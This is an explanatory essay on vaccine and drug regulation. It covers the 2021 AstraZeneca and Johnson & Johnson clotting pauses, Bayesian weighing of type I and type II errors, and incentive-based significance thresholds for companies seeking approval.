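By March 10, 2021, European regulators had received reports of 30 blood clots among about 5 million recipients of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, or six per million, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022). Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine the next day. Seventeen European Union countries had done so by March 16, *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports. On March 18 the European Medicines Agency said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed using the vaccine within days, but Denmark and Norway did not.

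US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13, after six recipients developed clots in the veins of the brain together with a low platelet count. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes the review by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that followed. By April 21, doctors had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting disorder, and three of the patients had died. Thirteen of the 15 were women aged 18 to 49, a group with seven cases per million doses. Because symptoms usually began about eight days after vaccination, doctors found this very rare harm less than seven weeks after the FDA authorized the vaccine. Officials ended the pause on April 23 and added a warning to the vaccine.

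The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six COVID-19 deaths in a month and cause seven cases of the disorder. If a fifth of those cases were fatal, the vaccine would kill one or two women and save six, so even the group at greatest risk of the disorder was safer with this vaccine than with none. But a young woman who could get Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine had little reason to choose this one, since nobody had reported these brain clots with low platelets after either of those. In women aged 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case.

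### The deaths that a pause causes

A pause is also a delay, and people can die because of it. A rough estimate based on the CDC's figures is that the ten-day American pause would have led to 50 to 110 deaths. Judging by the earlier pace of vaccination, the pause postponed 1 to 2 million doses. With the mix of ages that the CDC expected afterward, each million doses would have prevented about 160 deaths a month. The real death toll was probably lower, because many people could get another vaccine. The postponed doses would have caused three to five cases of the clotting disorder and perhaps one death.

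This comparison leaves out the value of warning doctors. Heparin, a common treatment for blood clots, is not recommended for this disorder, and officials issued an alert about treatment the day the pause began. But they could have done so without stopping vaccination.

In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) modeled what would happen if Italy and France permanently stopped giving 100,000 AstraZeneca doses a day. In the model, this caused about 9,000 more COVID-19 deaths in Italy and 1,200 more in France over 500 days. They compared this with a worst case in which the vaccine caused every reported clot and every clot was fatal, killing about 300 people in each country. With a more typical death rate from clots, the number fell to about 15.

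The researchers concluded that stopping the vaccine would cause at least ten times as many deaths as clots would. That holds for Italy, but in France the worst-case estimate of clot deaths is a quarter of the deaths from stopping. The model also excludes other vaccines, and most real suspensions lasted only about a week. For short pauses, the researchers also found that vaccinating at double speed afterward, for as many days as the pause had lasted, undid only about half of the damage, because people who caught the virus during the pause had already passed it on.

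A pause is more dangerous where no other vaccine is available. South Africa was relying on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine when it followed the United States in pausing it, and its program stopped for two weeks just as a large wave of infections was beginning. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* found no study of the consequences.

### Does caution protect trust?

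Regulators often defend caution by saying it protects public confidence, but critics of the 2021 vaccine pauses feared that stopping a vaccine would frighten people out of taking it.

The pauses hurt the reputation of the vaccines involved. MacNeil and colleagues report that Americans' willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent by April 19. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* compared use of the AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines in Italy. During the suspension week, AstraZeneca vaccinations fell by 46 daily doses per 100,000 inhabitants. After they resumed, the shortfall grew to 63 and, two weeks later, to 86, leaving the rate 58 percent lower than expected. News reports about clots had no significant effect before the suspension, so people seem to have reacted mainly to the authorities' doubts.

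These figures don't show how many Italians went unvaccinated, because someone who switched from AstraZeneca to Pfizer widened the gap between the two vaccines but was still protected. The more important question is whether the pauses put people off COVID-19 vaccines in general.

Some surveys suggest that suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine reduced vaccine acceptance, at least briefly. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, compared survey answers from March 10 with those from the next six days. Acceptance fell by 11 percentage points in the five countries that suspended the vaccine and hardly changed in the three that didn't. But the baseline was a single day with only about 70 respondents per country, and acceptance partly recovered in April.

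*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used a larger European survey and found that hesitancy rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly subsided. The increase was concentrated among people with little trust in science. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Fallucchi, 2022) found that the European Medicines Agency's statement of March 18 restored people's intention to get vaccinated.

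Jain and Lorgelly measured vaccinations rather than opinions, comparing 19 European countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine with nine that didn't and adjusting for vaccine supply. The share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine fell by half a percentage point in the countries that paused, which was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation from their published result, the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 5, so the study is only weak evidence that pausing had no effect. People in the other nine countries had also heard about the clots, which would make any effect harder to detect.

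American studies are similarly mixed. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. Its data ended three days after the pause. PolitiFact reported that one poll found more enthusiasm for vaccination after the pause, while another found more concern about side effects.

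In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) surveyed unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off, so the pause didn't start the rise. Some of the rise may have occurred without anyone changing their mind, because willing people got vaccinated and left the unvaccinated group.

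The highest estimate of the damage comes from an undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022). It estimated that the American pause left 11 million fewer people vaccinated by mid-June and led to as many as 500 more COVID-19 deaths. If so, lost confidence caused more deaths than the postponed doses did. But the estimate depends on how quickly vaccination would have continued without the pause, and the pace was probably slowing anyway because the most enthusiastic people had already had their doses.

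The pauses probably made people slightly less willing to be vaccinated in general for a short time, and there is little sign that they made people more willing. Caution may still protect trust, because nobody knows how people would have reacted if regulators had carried on and the public had learned about the clots later. Petersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but could maintain their trust in health authorities.

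The pauses also provide little evidence about Krause and Gruber's argument for the two-month rule, which concerned testing before authorization. Dengvaxia provides better evidence. If officials had known about the vaccine's danger before April 2016, they could have limited it to children who had already had dengue, and might have avoided much of the damage to trust as well as the injuries.

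## How can the two errors be weighed on one scale?

A regulator can compare the two errors by deciding how bad each outcome would be, estimating how likely each one is, and choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call this Bayesian decision analysis. Researchers who applied it to COVID-19 in 2020 concluded that regulators should accept weaker evidence that a vaccine works when an epidemic is spreading fast. But they assumed that a bad vaccine would be ineffective but harmless. If it might also kill people, the choice between approving it and waiting depends largely on how deadly it could be and whether more testing would reveal the danger.

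### From losses to a significance level

Suppose a drug either works or is useless, and a trial has to settle which. The expected loss from using a particular threshold is:

*(chance the drug is useless × chance a useless drug passes × loss from approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance a working drug fails × loss from rejecting it)*

The significance level is the chance that a useless drug passes. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter level keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones. The best level minimizes the total expected harm from both errors.

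In *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, Grieve (2024) calculates the best significance level for a trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome, with 64 patients in each group. If approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the drug is equally likely to be useless or good, the best level is 3.6 percent. At that level, the trial would miss a good drug 15 percent of the time.

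The same formula can show how a regulator who always uses the customary level of 2.5 percent is implicitly weighing the two errors. In this trial, that level would be best only if approving a useless drug were about 4.7 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If rejecting a good drug were instead three times as bad as approving a useless one, the best level would be about 15 percent.

According to Grieve, the statisticians Savage and Lindley were the first to propose minimizing a weighted average of the two error rates, starting in 1961. Regulators mostly kept to fixed error rates instead.

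### Why pancreatic and prostate cancer differ

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) applied the method to 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. In their model, a bad drug does nothing for the disease and has side effects. They used national data on harm from medical treatment to set the loss from approving one at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death.

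They measured the loss from rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease, which they calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. They also counted losses from the trial itself, because some volunteers take a drug that may be useless and every extra volunteer delays a good drug for everyone else. They assumed each drug had a 50 percent chance of working.

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients per group |
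|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9 percent | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6 percent | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1 percent | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3 percent | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2 percent | 2,414 |

For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is about ten times as bad as taking a bad one (0.71 against 0.07), so the best test is lenient. For prostate cancer, the side effects of a bad drug outweigh the average severity of the disease, so the best test is stricter than the customary 2.5 percent significance level. The published version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reports best significance levels of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

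These results only partly support the FDA's critics, because a single threshold for every disease is too cautious for some patients and not cautious enough for others. The model's threshold for each disease is only a rough estimate. It uses the average severity of prostate cancer across everyone who has it, but a man with an advanced tumor might reasonably want a much more lenient test. It also assigns the same side effects to every drug.

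### The epidemic version

*Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* (Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to an infectious disease. Lo disclosed that he invests in biotechnology companies, which tend to gain from easier approval, but the team published its code so that others could change the assumptions.

In one simulation of an epidemic in a population of 300 million, each infection counts as a loss of 1 and each death as a loss of 100. The losses depend on when the countermeasure is approved.

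| | Never approved | Approved during the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Product is useless** | No loss | 0.2 for each person who has yet to catch the virus but will |
| **Product works** | 1 for every infection and 100 for every death in the whole epidemic | 1 for every infection and 100 for every death before approval |

The 0.2 represents the harm from false security. The researchers based the chance that a product works on the industry's record. About 40 percent of vaccine programs had succeeded, compared with 23 percent of programs for other drugs against infections.

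The next table gives the best significance levels for trials of a fixed size. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune and there are no restrictions. Except where noted, the disease is as deadly as COVID-19 and 0.1 percent of people are infected at the start.

| Scenario | Drug | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number of 2 | 7.1 percent | 13.6 percent |
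| Reproduction number of 4 | 17.3 percent | 28.1 percent |
| Falls from 3 to 1.5 as restrictions take effect | 14.4 percent | 26.4 percent |
| 2, with a tenth as many people infected at the start | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 2, with a death counting as only 10 infections | 4.7 percent | 8.9 percent |
| 2, with a disease as deadly as MERS | 35.3 percent | 64.2 percent |

Vaccines get a more lenient test than drugs in this model only because more of them had succeeded in the past. But the fourth row shows that if the trial begins while the virus is still rare, the best significance level for a vaccine is about the customary one, because there is time to run a bigger trial.

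At a level of 13.6 percent, nearly one in five approved vaccines would be useless, compared with one in 25 at the customary level. Out of 1,000 candidates, 400 would work, and a trial that detects 90 percent of good vaccines would pass 360 of them. It would also pass about 82 of the 600 useless ones. The researchers accept this because rejecting or delaying a good vaccine does so much more harm in their model.

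The exact percentages depend too much on the assumptions to be taken as recommendations. When the researchers varied five of their assumptions, the best level for a drug ranged from 0.1 to 85.3 percent, although half the results fell between 2.7 and 19.9 percent. The chance that the drug works and the strength of its effect made the most difference.

The trials in the model are also too small for a real vaccine. At a reproduction number of 2, the best vaccine trial has 181 people in each group, because researchers in the model can tell whether the product worked a week after each person receives it, which is far too soon for a vaccine. At the rate of illness in Pfizer's trial, there would have been only about one case among 362 volunteers by the time of the first results. The model is much better suited to a treatment for people who are already sick.

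A more lenient level also would not have sped up the last steps before Pfizer's authorization. The evidence that the vaccine prevented illness was strong enough to pass any of these tests, and the FDA was waiting for safety data.

### What if the vaccine could kill people?

Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that a false approval would be much worse for a vaccine that might set off a dangerous immune reaction than for an air filter, and they favored faster approval of treatments "known to be safe." But their loss table leaves out any harm done by the product itself, so approving salt water counts as the same loss as approving a vaccine that kills.

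The penalty for false security is large in a fast epidemic. If 200 million people will still catch the virus, approving a useless vaccine counts the same as 400,000 deaths, and a rare side effect would add little to that. But the penalty shrinks as the virus comes under control, because fewer people will still catch it. In an extreme case, where a disease is as deadly as MERS and its reproduction number falls from 3 to 1.5, the best vaccine trial by this measure has only seven people in each group and passes a useless vaccine 79 percent of the time. That is too little evidence to justify injecting millions of people, because a dangerous vaccine injures its recipients whether or not the virus is spreading.

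The missing loss, deaths caused by the vaccine, is the number of people vaccinated multiplied by the share of them it kills. Suppose that a 30-day delay leads to 53,000 deaths, the main estimate for the United States by Więcek and colleagues, and that 200 million people will be vaccinated. Approving the vaccine a month earlier would then save 53,000 people, and the extra risk would have to kill about one in 3,800 recipients to cancel that gain.

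A vaccine that killed recipients at the break-even rate of one in 3,800 would be far deadlier than the vaccines behind the best-known scares. That rate is about 260 deaths per million recipients, while the 1976 swine flu vaccine killed fewer than one per million. If the estimate of 53,000 is double the true figure, the break-even rate is still about one in 7,500.

The calculation assumes that all 200 million people are vaccinated before anyone discovers the harm, which is realistic only if the harm is slow to appear. If doctors noticed it after 10 million vaccinations and officials halted the program at once, the vaccine would have to kill about one in 190 recipients to cancel the gain.

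In practice the regulator doesn't know whether the vaccine is harmful. As in the example at the beginning, suppose it is either good or harmful, and that a harmful one saves nobody. Waiting breaks even when:

*chance it is harmful × chance the tests find the flaw × deaths if it is harmful = chance it is good × deaths from the delay*

The left side is the expected number of deaths that waiting would prevent, and the right side is the expected number it would cause. The table applies this comparison to a 30-day delay and 200 million recipients.

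| Share of recipients killed by a harmful vaccine | Deaths if it is harmful | Break-even probability if the tests are sure to find the flaw | Break-even probability if they have an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000,000 | 2.6 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 21 percent | 35 percent |
| 1 in 3,800 | 53,000 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 73 percent | 84 percent |

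If the worst fear is that a vaccine would kill one in 10,000 recipients, the regulator should approve it unless it is probably harmful. If the fear is that it would kill one in 100, a 3 percent chance of that is enough to justify waiting a month, provided that the tests would find the flaw.

A large trial can rule out much of this danger before a regulator has to decide whether to wait. About 21,700 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial. If it had killed one in 3,800 of them during the follow-up, five or six would have died, and investigators would probably have noticed. In a trial with only 181 vaccinated people, the chance of even one such death would be about 5 percent. So a regulator who accepts a much smaller trial to save time also gives up most of the evidence about safety. After a large trial, the main remaining worries are harm that appears later and harm to people unlike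 the volunteers.

### When is waiting worth it?

Waiting can save lives only if the regulator might learn something that would change the decision. Suppose a month of study could reveal a side effect that kills one in 100,000 recipients, or about 2,000 people out of 200 million. A vaccine that saves 53,000 people by arriving a month earlier would still be worth approving. If the regulator would approve it whatever the study finds, delaying approval for the study only adds deaths. Researchers can look for the side effect while vaccination goes on.

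A study may not be worth waiting for even if its findings could change the decision. Suppose a vaccine has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that kills one in 1,000. Approving it now leads to 10,000 expected deaths from the flaw. Even a perfect study could prevent at most those 10,000 deaths, but a month's delay leads to about 50,000 expected deaths. The study would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about six days.

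A short wait is especially hard to justify when the main danger is latent harm. If a flaw takes a year to appear, another month of follow-up has almost no chance of finding it but still delays the countermeasure. Waiting the full year might reveal the flaw, but in a severe epidemic hundreds of thousands of people could die because of the delay. Sometimes a targeted laboratory test or longer follow-up of the first volunteers will reveal more than postponing the decision for everyone.

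The same method applies to the FDA's two-month rule. Suppose the rule delayed vaccination by a week, causing 12,000 deaths, the upper end of the earlier estimate for one week. If the feared flaw would kill one in 1,000 people, the delay was justified only if the vaccine had at least about a 6 percent chance of having that flaw and the extra data were sure to reveal it. That probability seems high for a vaccine that about 20,000 people had already taken, although the rule's defenders also wanted to protect public confidence.

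New information can also change who should get a vaccine, as it could have with Dengvaxia. The benefit of waiting is then the harm prevented among the people officials would have excluded.

*Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (Arjas and Gasbarra, 2026) builds a similar comparison into the trial itself. Researchers can stop without a clear result if they predict that the losses from continuing would outweigh the gains.

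### Whose losses count?

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how bad each loss would be. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than shareholders do, because shareholders would have to pay for lawsuits. They suggest basing the weight given to each loss on national data on the burden of disease and on what patients tell regulators, so that the weights are public. Critics can then see which weight they object to, even though the weights aren't neutral.

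A vaccine may injure different people from the ones it saves. The break-even rate of one in 3,800 is an average over 200 million recipients, whose risks from COVID-19 differed widely. The nursing home study estimated that starting vaccination five weeks earlier would have prevented 14,000 deaths among about 1.4 million residents. The vaccine would have had to kill one in 100 of them to cancel that benefit. A healthy 20-year-old had far less to gain, so a much rarer side effect could outweigh the benefit of early vaccination.

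Some people also give more weight to deaths caused by a vaccine than to deaths from the disease, about twice as much on average in Ritov and Baron's experiment. Counting vaccine deaths double would lower the break-even rate from one in 3,800 to about one in 7,500. A regulator who did this would still approve a vaccine far more dangerous than the one from 1976.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

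Prior probabilities are often the most disputed part of a Bayesian analysis. The industry's past success rate is a reasonable starting point for efficacy, but it leaves out what researchers know about a particular product. Regulators have even less evidence for estimating the probability of a hidden lethal flaw, especially in a vaccine made with new technology, because they have few comparable cases.

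A company could also choose a prior that helps its product pass. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at UCLA, sees value in Bayesian statistics but worries about other researchers manipulating their data to get the result they want.

In a related objection, four statisticians warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that priors specific to a company or investigator would make trials less objective. Gelman (2026) replied in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that a bad prior can indeed produce a bad conclusion, so researchers should state the prior openly and compare the result with an analysis that doesn't use it. He added that companies already make other choices that affect the result, such as the size of the effect they design a trial to detect.

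Openness helps most when outsiders have enough information to challenge the company's choice. Arjas and Gasbarra also suggest using two priors as a safeguard. The regulator approves one for judging whether the product works, and the company uses its own to decide whether to give up on the trial. An overconfident company could then waste its own money on a hopeless trial, but its optimism wouldn't help the product pass.

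A regulator doesn't always need a precise probability. In the earlier table, a vaccine that might kill one in 1,000 has a break-even probability of 21 percent. If the most pessimistic adviser puts the chance that it does at 5 percent and the most optimistic at 0.1 percent, both should favor approval. Their disagreement matters only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

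### Can trust have a price?

Even without a good estimate of how many people would die because of lost trust, a regulator can calculate how many such deaths it would take to change the decision.

In the earlier example, a vaccine has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that kills one in 1,000, and a month of testing would certainly find it. For waiting to be the better choice, a false approval would have to cause about 800,000 additional deaths through lost trust. This is hard to believe, so concern about trust shouldn't decide whether to wait. If the chance of the flaw is 20 percent, however, 12,000 additional deaths would be enough, and concern about trust could reasonably justify waiting.

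The calculation should include any trust lost through delay, as well as any lost by approving a harmful countermeasure. Counting only the latter would bias the result toward waiting.

### What the FDA's draft guidance permits

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, published in January 2026, leaves room for this kind of analysis. It covers trials meant to support a product's safety and effectiveness, but it is not binding, and it describes what the agency would consider without setting a new standard for approval.

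In a typical Bayesian trial, researchers combine earlier evidence with the new results to calculate the probability that the benefit is larger than some minimum. The trial succeeds if that probability is high enough. Under the guidance, a company can set the required probability so that a useless product passes no more than 2.5 percent of the time, the customary standard. If the prior accurately reflects existing evidence, the company and the FDA can instead decide directly how much doubt to accept. For example, requiring a 98 percent probability that a drug works means accepting up to a 2 percent probability that it doesn't.

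The guidance also allows a company to propose criteria that minimize expected loss, as Lo and his colleagues do. The losses can reflect the seriousness of the disease, the lack of other treatments, and the product's safety. A company could therefore include deaths a harmful vaccine might cause, which the epidemic model didn't include. But the guidance doesn't specify how to weigh vaccine deaths against deaths from delay, so the company and the FDA would have to agree on that for each trial.

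Most of the guidance's examples use Bayesian methods more modestly, to borrow data from earlier trials. For instance, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, in 2022 after a main analysis that combined its phase 3 trial with an earlier phase 2 trial. The FDA says these methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, because fewer patients are available for trials.

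Under the guidance, companies should choose and justify their priors in advance, look for unfavorable evidence as well as favorable evidence, and simulate what would happen if the new results contradicted the old ones. If several similar drugs have failed, a skeptical prior may be appropriate, so that a new one needs stronger results to pass. These rules would make it harder for a company to use only the studies that favor its product, but they work best when the FDA can find out about the studies the company left out.

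## What changes when the designer knows more than the regulator and gains from approval?

A company seeking approval usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, and approval is profitable even if the product is useless. A looser test therefore passes more of the useless products that companies submit and also encourages companies to submit more of them. Economists and statisticians have worked out how strict a test must be for a company to expect to lose money by submitting a useless product. This depends on the company's trial costs and the value of approval to it, and governments often change both in an epidemic.

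The applicant here is a company that wants to sell its product, doesn't want to hurt anyone, and reports its trial honestly. But it knows things the regulator doesn't, such as disappointing results from early experiments or its scientists' doubts. The regulator can't rely on the company's own account of how promising the product is, because a company with a weak candidate also has reason to sound confident.

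### Which products reach the regulator?

Companies abandon most of their drug candidates before the regulator sees them. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had gone beyond preclinical work. Companies had submitted only about one in six of them to the FDA. Many of the rest were failures that a company could revive if approval became easy enough.

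Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, treats the test mainly as a way to deter companies from testing products they know are useless. A company must pay for the trial before it knows the result. If it knows its product is useless, its chance of passing is the significance level, so it expects to lose money whenever that level is below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval.

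This is the safest policy for a regulator who fears that nearly all potential candidates are bad. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, argues that this fear is often reasonable because bad ideas take almost no effort to think up. A regulator who believes good candidates are more common should use a somewhat looser test, accepting a few slightly harmful products to pass more good ones.

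In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov calculates a break-even level of 14.9 percent for an average drug by dividing the cost of Phase 3 trials, $119.2 million, by the estimated profit from approval, about $802 million. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the level is 2.7 percent. These figures are rough because the $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug. Tetenov uses it as a stand-in for profit because another study had found the two to be about equal.

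### The C/4R rule

Tetenov's break-even level deters a company that is sure its product is useless, but a company with even a slight hope of success would still run the trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends a stricter significance level of about C/(4R), where C is the cost of the trial and R is what the company earns from approval. This is a quarter of the break-even level.

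Suppose the trial costs $50 million (C) and approval brings in $1 billion (R). At a 5 percent significance level, a useless product has a 5 percent chance of approval, so its expected revenue is $50 million and the company breaks even on average. At 1.25 percent, which is C/4R, the expected revenue is only $12.5 million, and the company loses $37.5 million on average.

The stricter level also limits the share of approved products that are useless. A company will pay for this trial only if it thinks the product has at least a 5 percent chance of passing. At most 1.25 percentage points of that can come from the possibility that the product is useless and passes by luck. The rest must come from the possibility that it works. So if companies judge their chances correctly, at most a quarter of the approved products will be useless. In general:

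*share of approved products that are useless ≤ significance level × R / C*

For example, suppose a candidate has a 1 percent chance of working, and a trial would detect a working product 80 percent of the time. At the 5 percent significance level, the candidate has about a 5.8 percent chance of passing, so the trial is worth paying for to the company, but 86 percent of the products approved this way would be useless. At the 1.25 percent level, the chance of passing falls to about 2 percent, and the company drops the candidate.

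The regulator doesn't need its own estimate of how likely the product is to work, because it can infer something about the company's estimate from the company's willingness to pay. This avoids part of the dispute over prior probabilities. Bates and colleagues prove that the same limit holds, in terms of expected numbers, even if companies misjudge individual products, as long as companies as a group don't expect to lose money on their trials.

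The choice of a quarter is a judgment. Bates and colleagues accept that many useless approvals because they think rejecting a good drug usually does society more harm than approving a useless one. A regulator who would tolerate only a tenth would use C/10R.

Going above the break-even level can be much worse than going slightly below it. In one of their examples, approval is worth 100 times the cost of the trial, and only 1 percent of companies have a promising product. The other 99 percent know their products are useless and don't run trials until the level reaches 1 percent. Their figures imply that the share of approvals going to useless products then jumps from about 3 percent to 93 percent.

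### Is the FDA's usual test too strict?

Bates and colleagues estimate that the FDA's traditional requirement of two successful trials gives a useless drug only a 0.0625 percent chance of approval. If trials cost $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion, at most 1.25 percent of approved drugs would be useless, so they think the FDA could loosen its test for drugs with those costs and revenues. But if approval would bring in $100 billion, a company testing a useless drug would make an average profit of $13 million even under the two-trial rule.

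The calculation matters more since the FDA moved to one main trial in 2026. If the only requirement were a single trial at the customary 2.5 percent significance level, a company testing a useless drug in a $50 million trial would break even on average with $2 billion in revenue from approval. The agency also wants confirmatory evidence, so the actual standard is stricter.

The cost of earlier trials is another deterrent. An article in The Cancer Letter describes a hypothetical company that develops 400 useless cancer drugs. In this example, 360 fail in phase 2, at $5 million each, and the other 40 go through phase 3 for a total of $880 million and lead to one approval. The company spends about $2.7 billion, two-thirds of it on phase 2. If companies skip or shorten early trials in an epidemic, they avoid much of that cost.

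A test can also be so strict that companies give up on good products. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let companies choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. In their model, making the test stricter than the break-even level prevents no false approvals and keeps some products that are better than existing ones from reaching the regulator. This result differs from the C/4R rule because companies in the model know exactly how good their products are, so none of them enters a bad one by mistake. Real companies are often unsure, which is a reason to make the test stricter.

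*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) gives another reason for leniency. In its model, the company and the regulator start with the same information, and the company pays for research until it applies for approval or gives up. The regulator learns from the research without paying for it, so it is always tempted to ask for more. A company that expects this will give up sooner after discouraging results. The regulator therefore does better to commit to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise set, and the company benefits too. But if the regulator also cares about the cost of research, it may do better to commit to a stricter standard, to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs.

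Carpenter and Ting studied what a regulator can infer from how much testing a company has paid for. In their model, the regulator can deter the worst products but can't keep out those just below its standard. If the company applies after little testing, bad approvals are more likely when testing is cheap for the company, as it usually is for large firms. After long testing, bad approvals are more likely when testing is expensive, because the regulator takes the company's persistence as a sign of confidence. FDA approval records were consistent with these predictions, although such data can't establish the cause.

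### Looser tests and public money in an epidemic

Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended significance levels of 13.6 to 28.1 percent for vaccines in fast epidemics. Hossain and colleagues collected rough figures of $886 million for a vaccine's typical fixed costs and $6.9 billion to $36.9 billion for its revenue. Dividing cost by revenue gives a break-even significance level between 2.4 and 12.8 percent, before adding the cost of each volunteer. The break-even level is lower for a shelved vaccine, because the company has already paid for much of the research and will consider only its remaining costs.

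The epidemic model's 40 percent success rate for vaccine candidates is based on companies that faced strict tests. If a 13.6 percent significance level attracted ten times as many useless candidates, the useless share of approved vaccines would rise from nearly 20 percent to about 69 percent. The extra candidates would also compete with good ones for volunteers and reviewers. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), an earlier paper by Bates and his co-authors, warns that low-value applications could overwhelm a regulator who ignores the profit motive.

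Governments can make this problem worse by paying for trials or promising to buy the product. The next table uses the same $50 million trial and 1.25 percent level to show how different kinds of support change the prospects of a useless product.

| Government support | Average result for a useless product | Break-even significance level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loss of $37.5 million | 5 percent |
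| Pays 80 percent of the trial in advance | Gain of $2.5 million | 1 percent |
| Repays 80 percent of the trial if the product is approved | Loss of $37 million | 4.8 percent |
| Guarantees purchases that double revenue | Loss of $25 million | 2.5 percent |
| Pays 80 percent in advance and guarantees the purchases | Gain of $15 million | 0.5 percent |

Paying a share of a company's costs in advance weakens screening the most, because the company no longer loses much if the product fails. Repaying the same share after approval hardly helps a company with a useless product, since the product will rarely be approved. It helps a company with a promising product much more, although a small company may not be able to wait for the money.

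*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies subsidies of this second kind. The company runs a series of trials and can stop after any of them, and the regulator repays part of the cost only if it approves the product. In simulations based on antibiotic development, this arrangement raised the benefit to society by more than 35 percent over a standard single-stage process. Part of that gain may come from testing in stages rather than from the subsidy.

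A government can still have good reasons to pay in advance, since a company may otherwise not develop a vaccine for an epidemic that might end before the vaccine is ready. But officials then have to do some of the screening themselves, by examining early data and choosing which candidates to fund. A looser approval test need not attract many useless products if officials choose well, but the test should be stricter if they fund nearly everyone.

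The regulator can also let a company earn more when its evidence is stronger, an approach that *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* develops. Suppose a useless product has a 1 percent chance of a very strong result and a 9 percent chance of a moderate one. The regulator could allow sales worth $2 billion after a strong result and $300 million after a moderate one. A useless product would then earn $47 million on average, less than the $50 million its trial costs. This would let a promising product reach some patients on moderate evidence without making useless products profitable. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to trials that researchers adjust as results come in.

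### What does protection from lawsuits change?

The C/4R calculation assumes that a bad product earns as much as a good one once approved. Bates and colleagues point out that lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay make bad products less profitable, so the real share of useless approvals is probably below their limit. In an emergency, some of these deterrents may disappear. Governments may protect manufacturers from lawsuits, and if they buy the doses themselves, insurers' reluctance to pay matters less.

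Suppose a company expects to pay $400 million in damages if it sells a useless product that also injures people. Approval is then worth $600 million instead of $1 billion, and the break-even level rises from 5 percent to 8.3 percent. Protection from lawsuits returns the break-even level to 5 percent, so the regulator needs a stricter test to deter the same company. If a useless product injures nobody, the protection makes little difference because few people would have sued.

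But protection from lawsuits also encourages companies with good products. Without it, a company may decide not to make even a safe vaccine, because it expects to be sued over illnesses that only coincidentally follow vaccination. A government could reduce this fear and preserve some deterrence by withholding protection from companies that conceal unfavorable data.

Revoking the authorization also reduces a bad product's earnings, but only if officials discover the problem early. If they stop sales when revenue reaches a tenth of what was expected, the company in the example earns $100 million instead of $1 billion. If the harm is slow to appear, the company may have sold nearly every dose before anyone notices.

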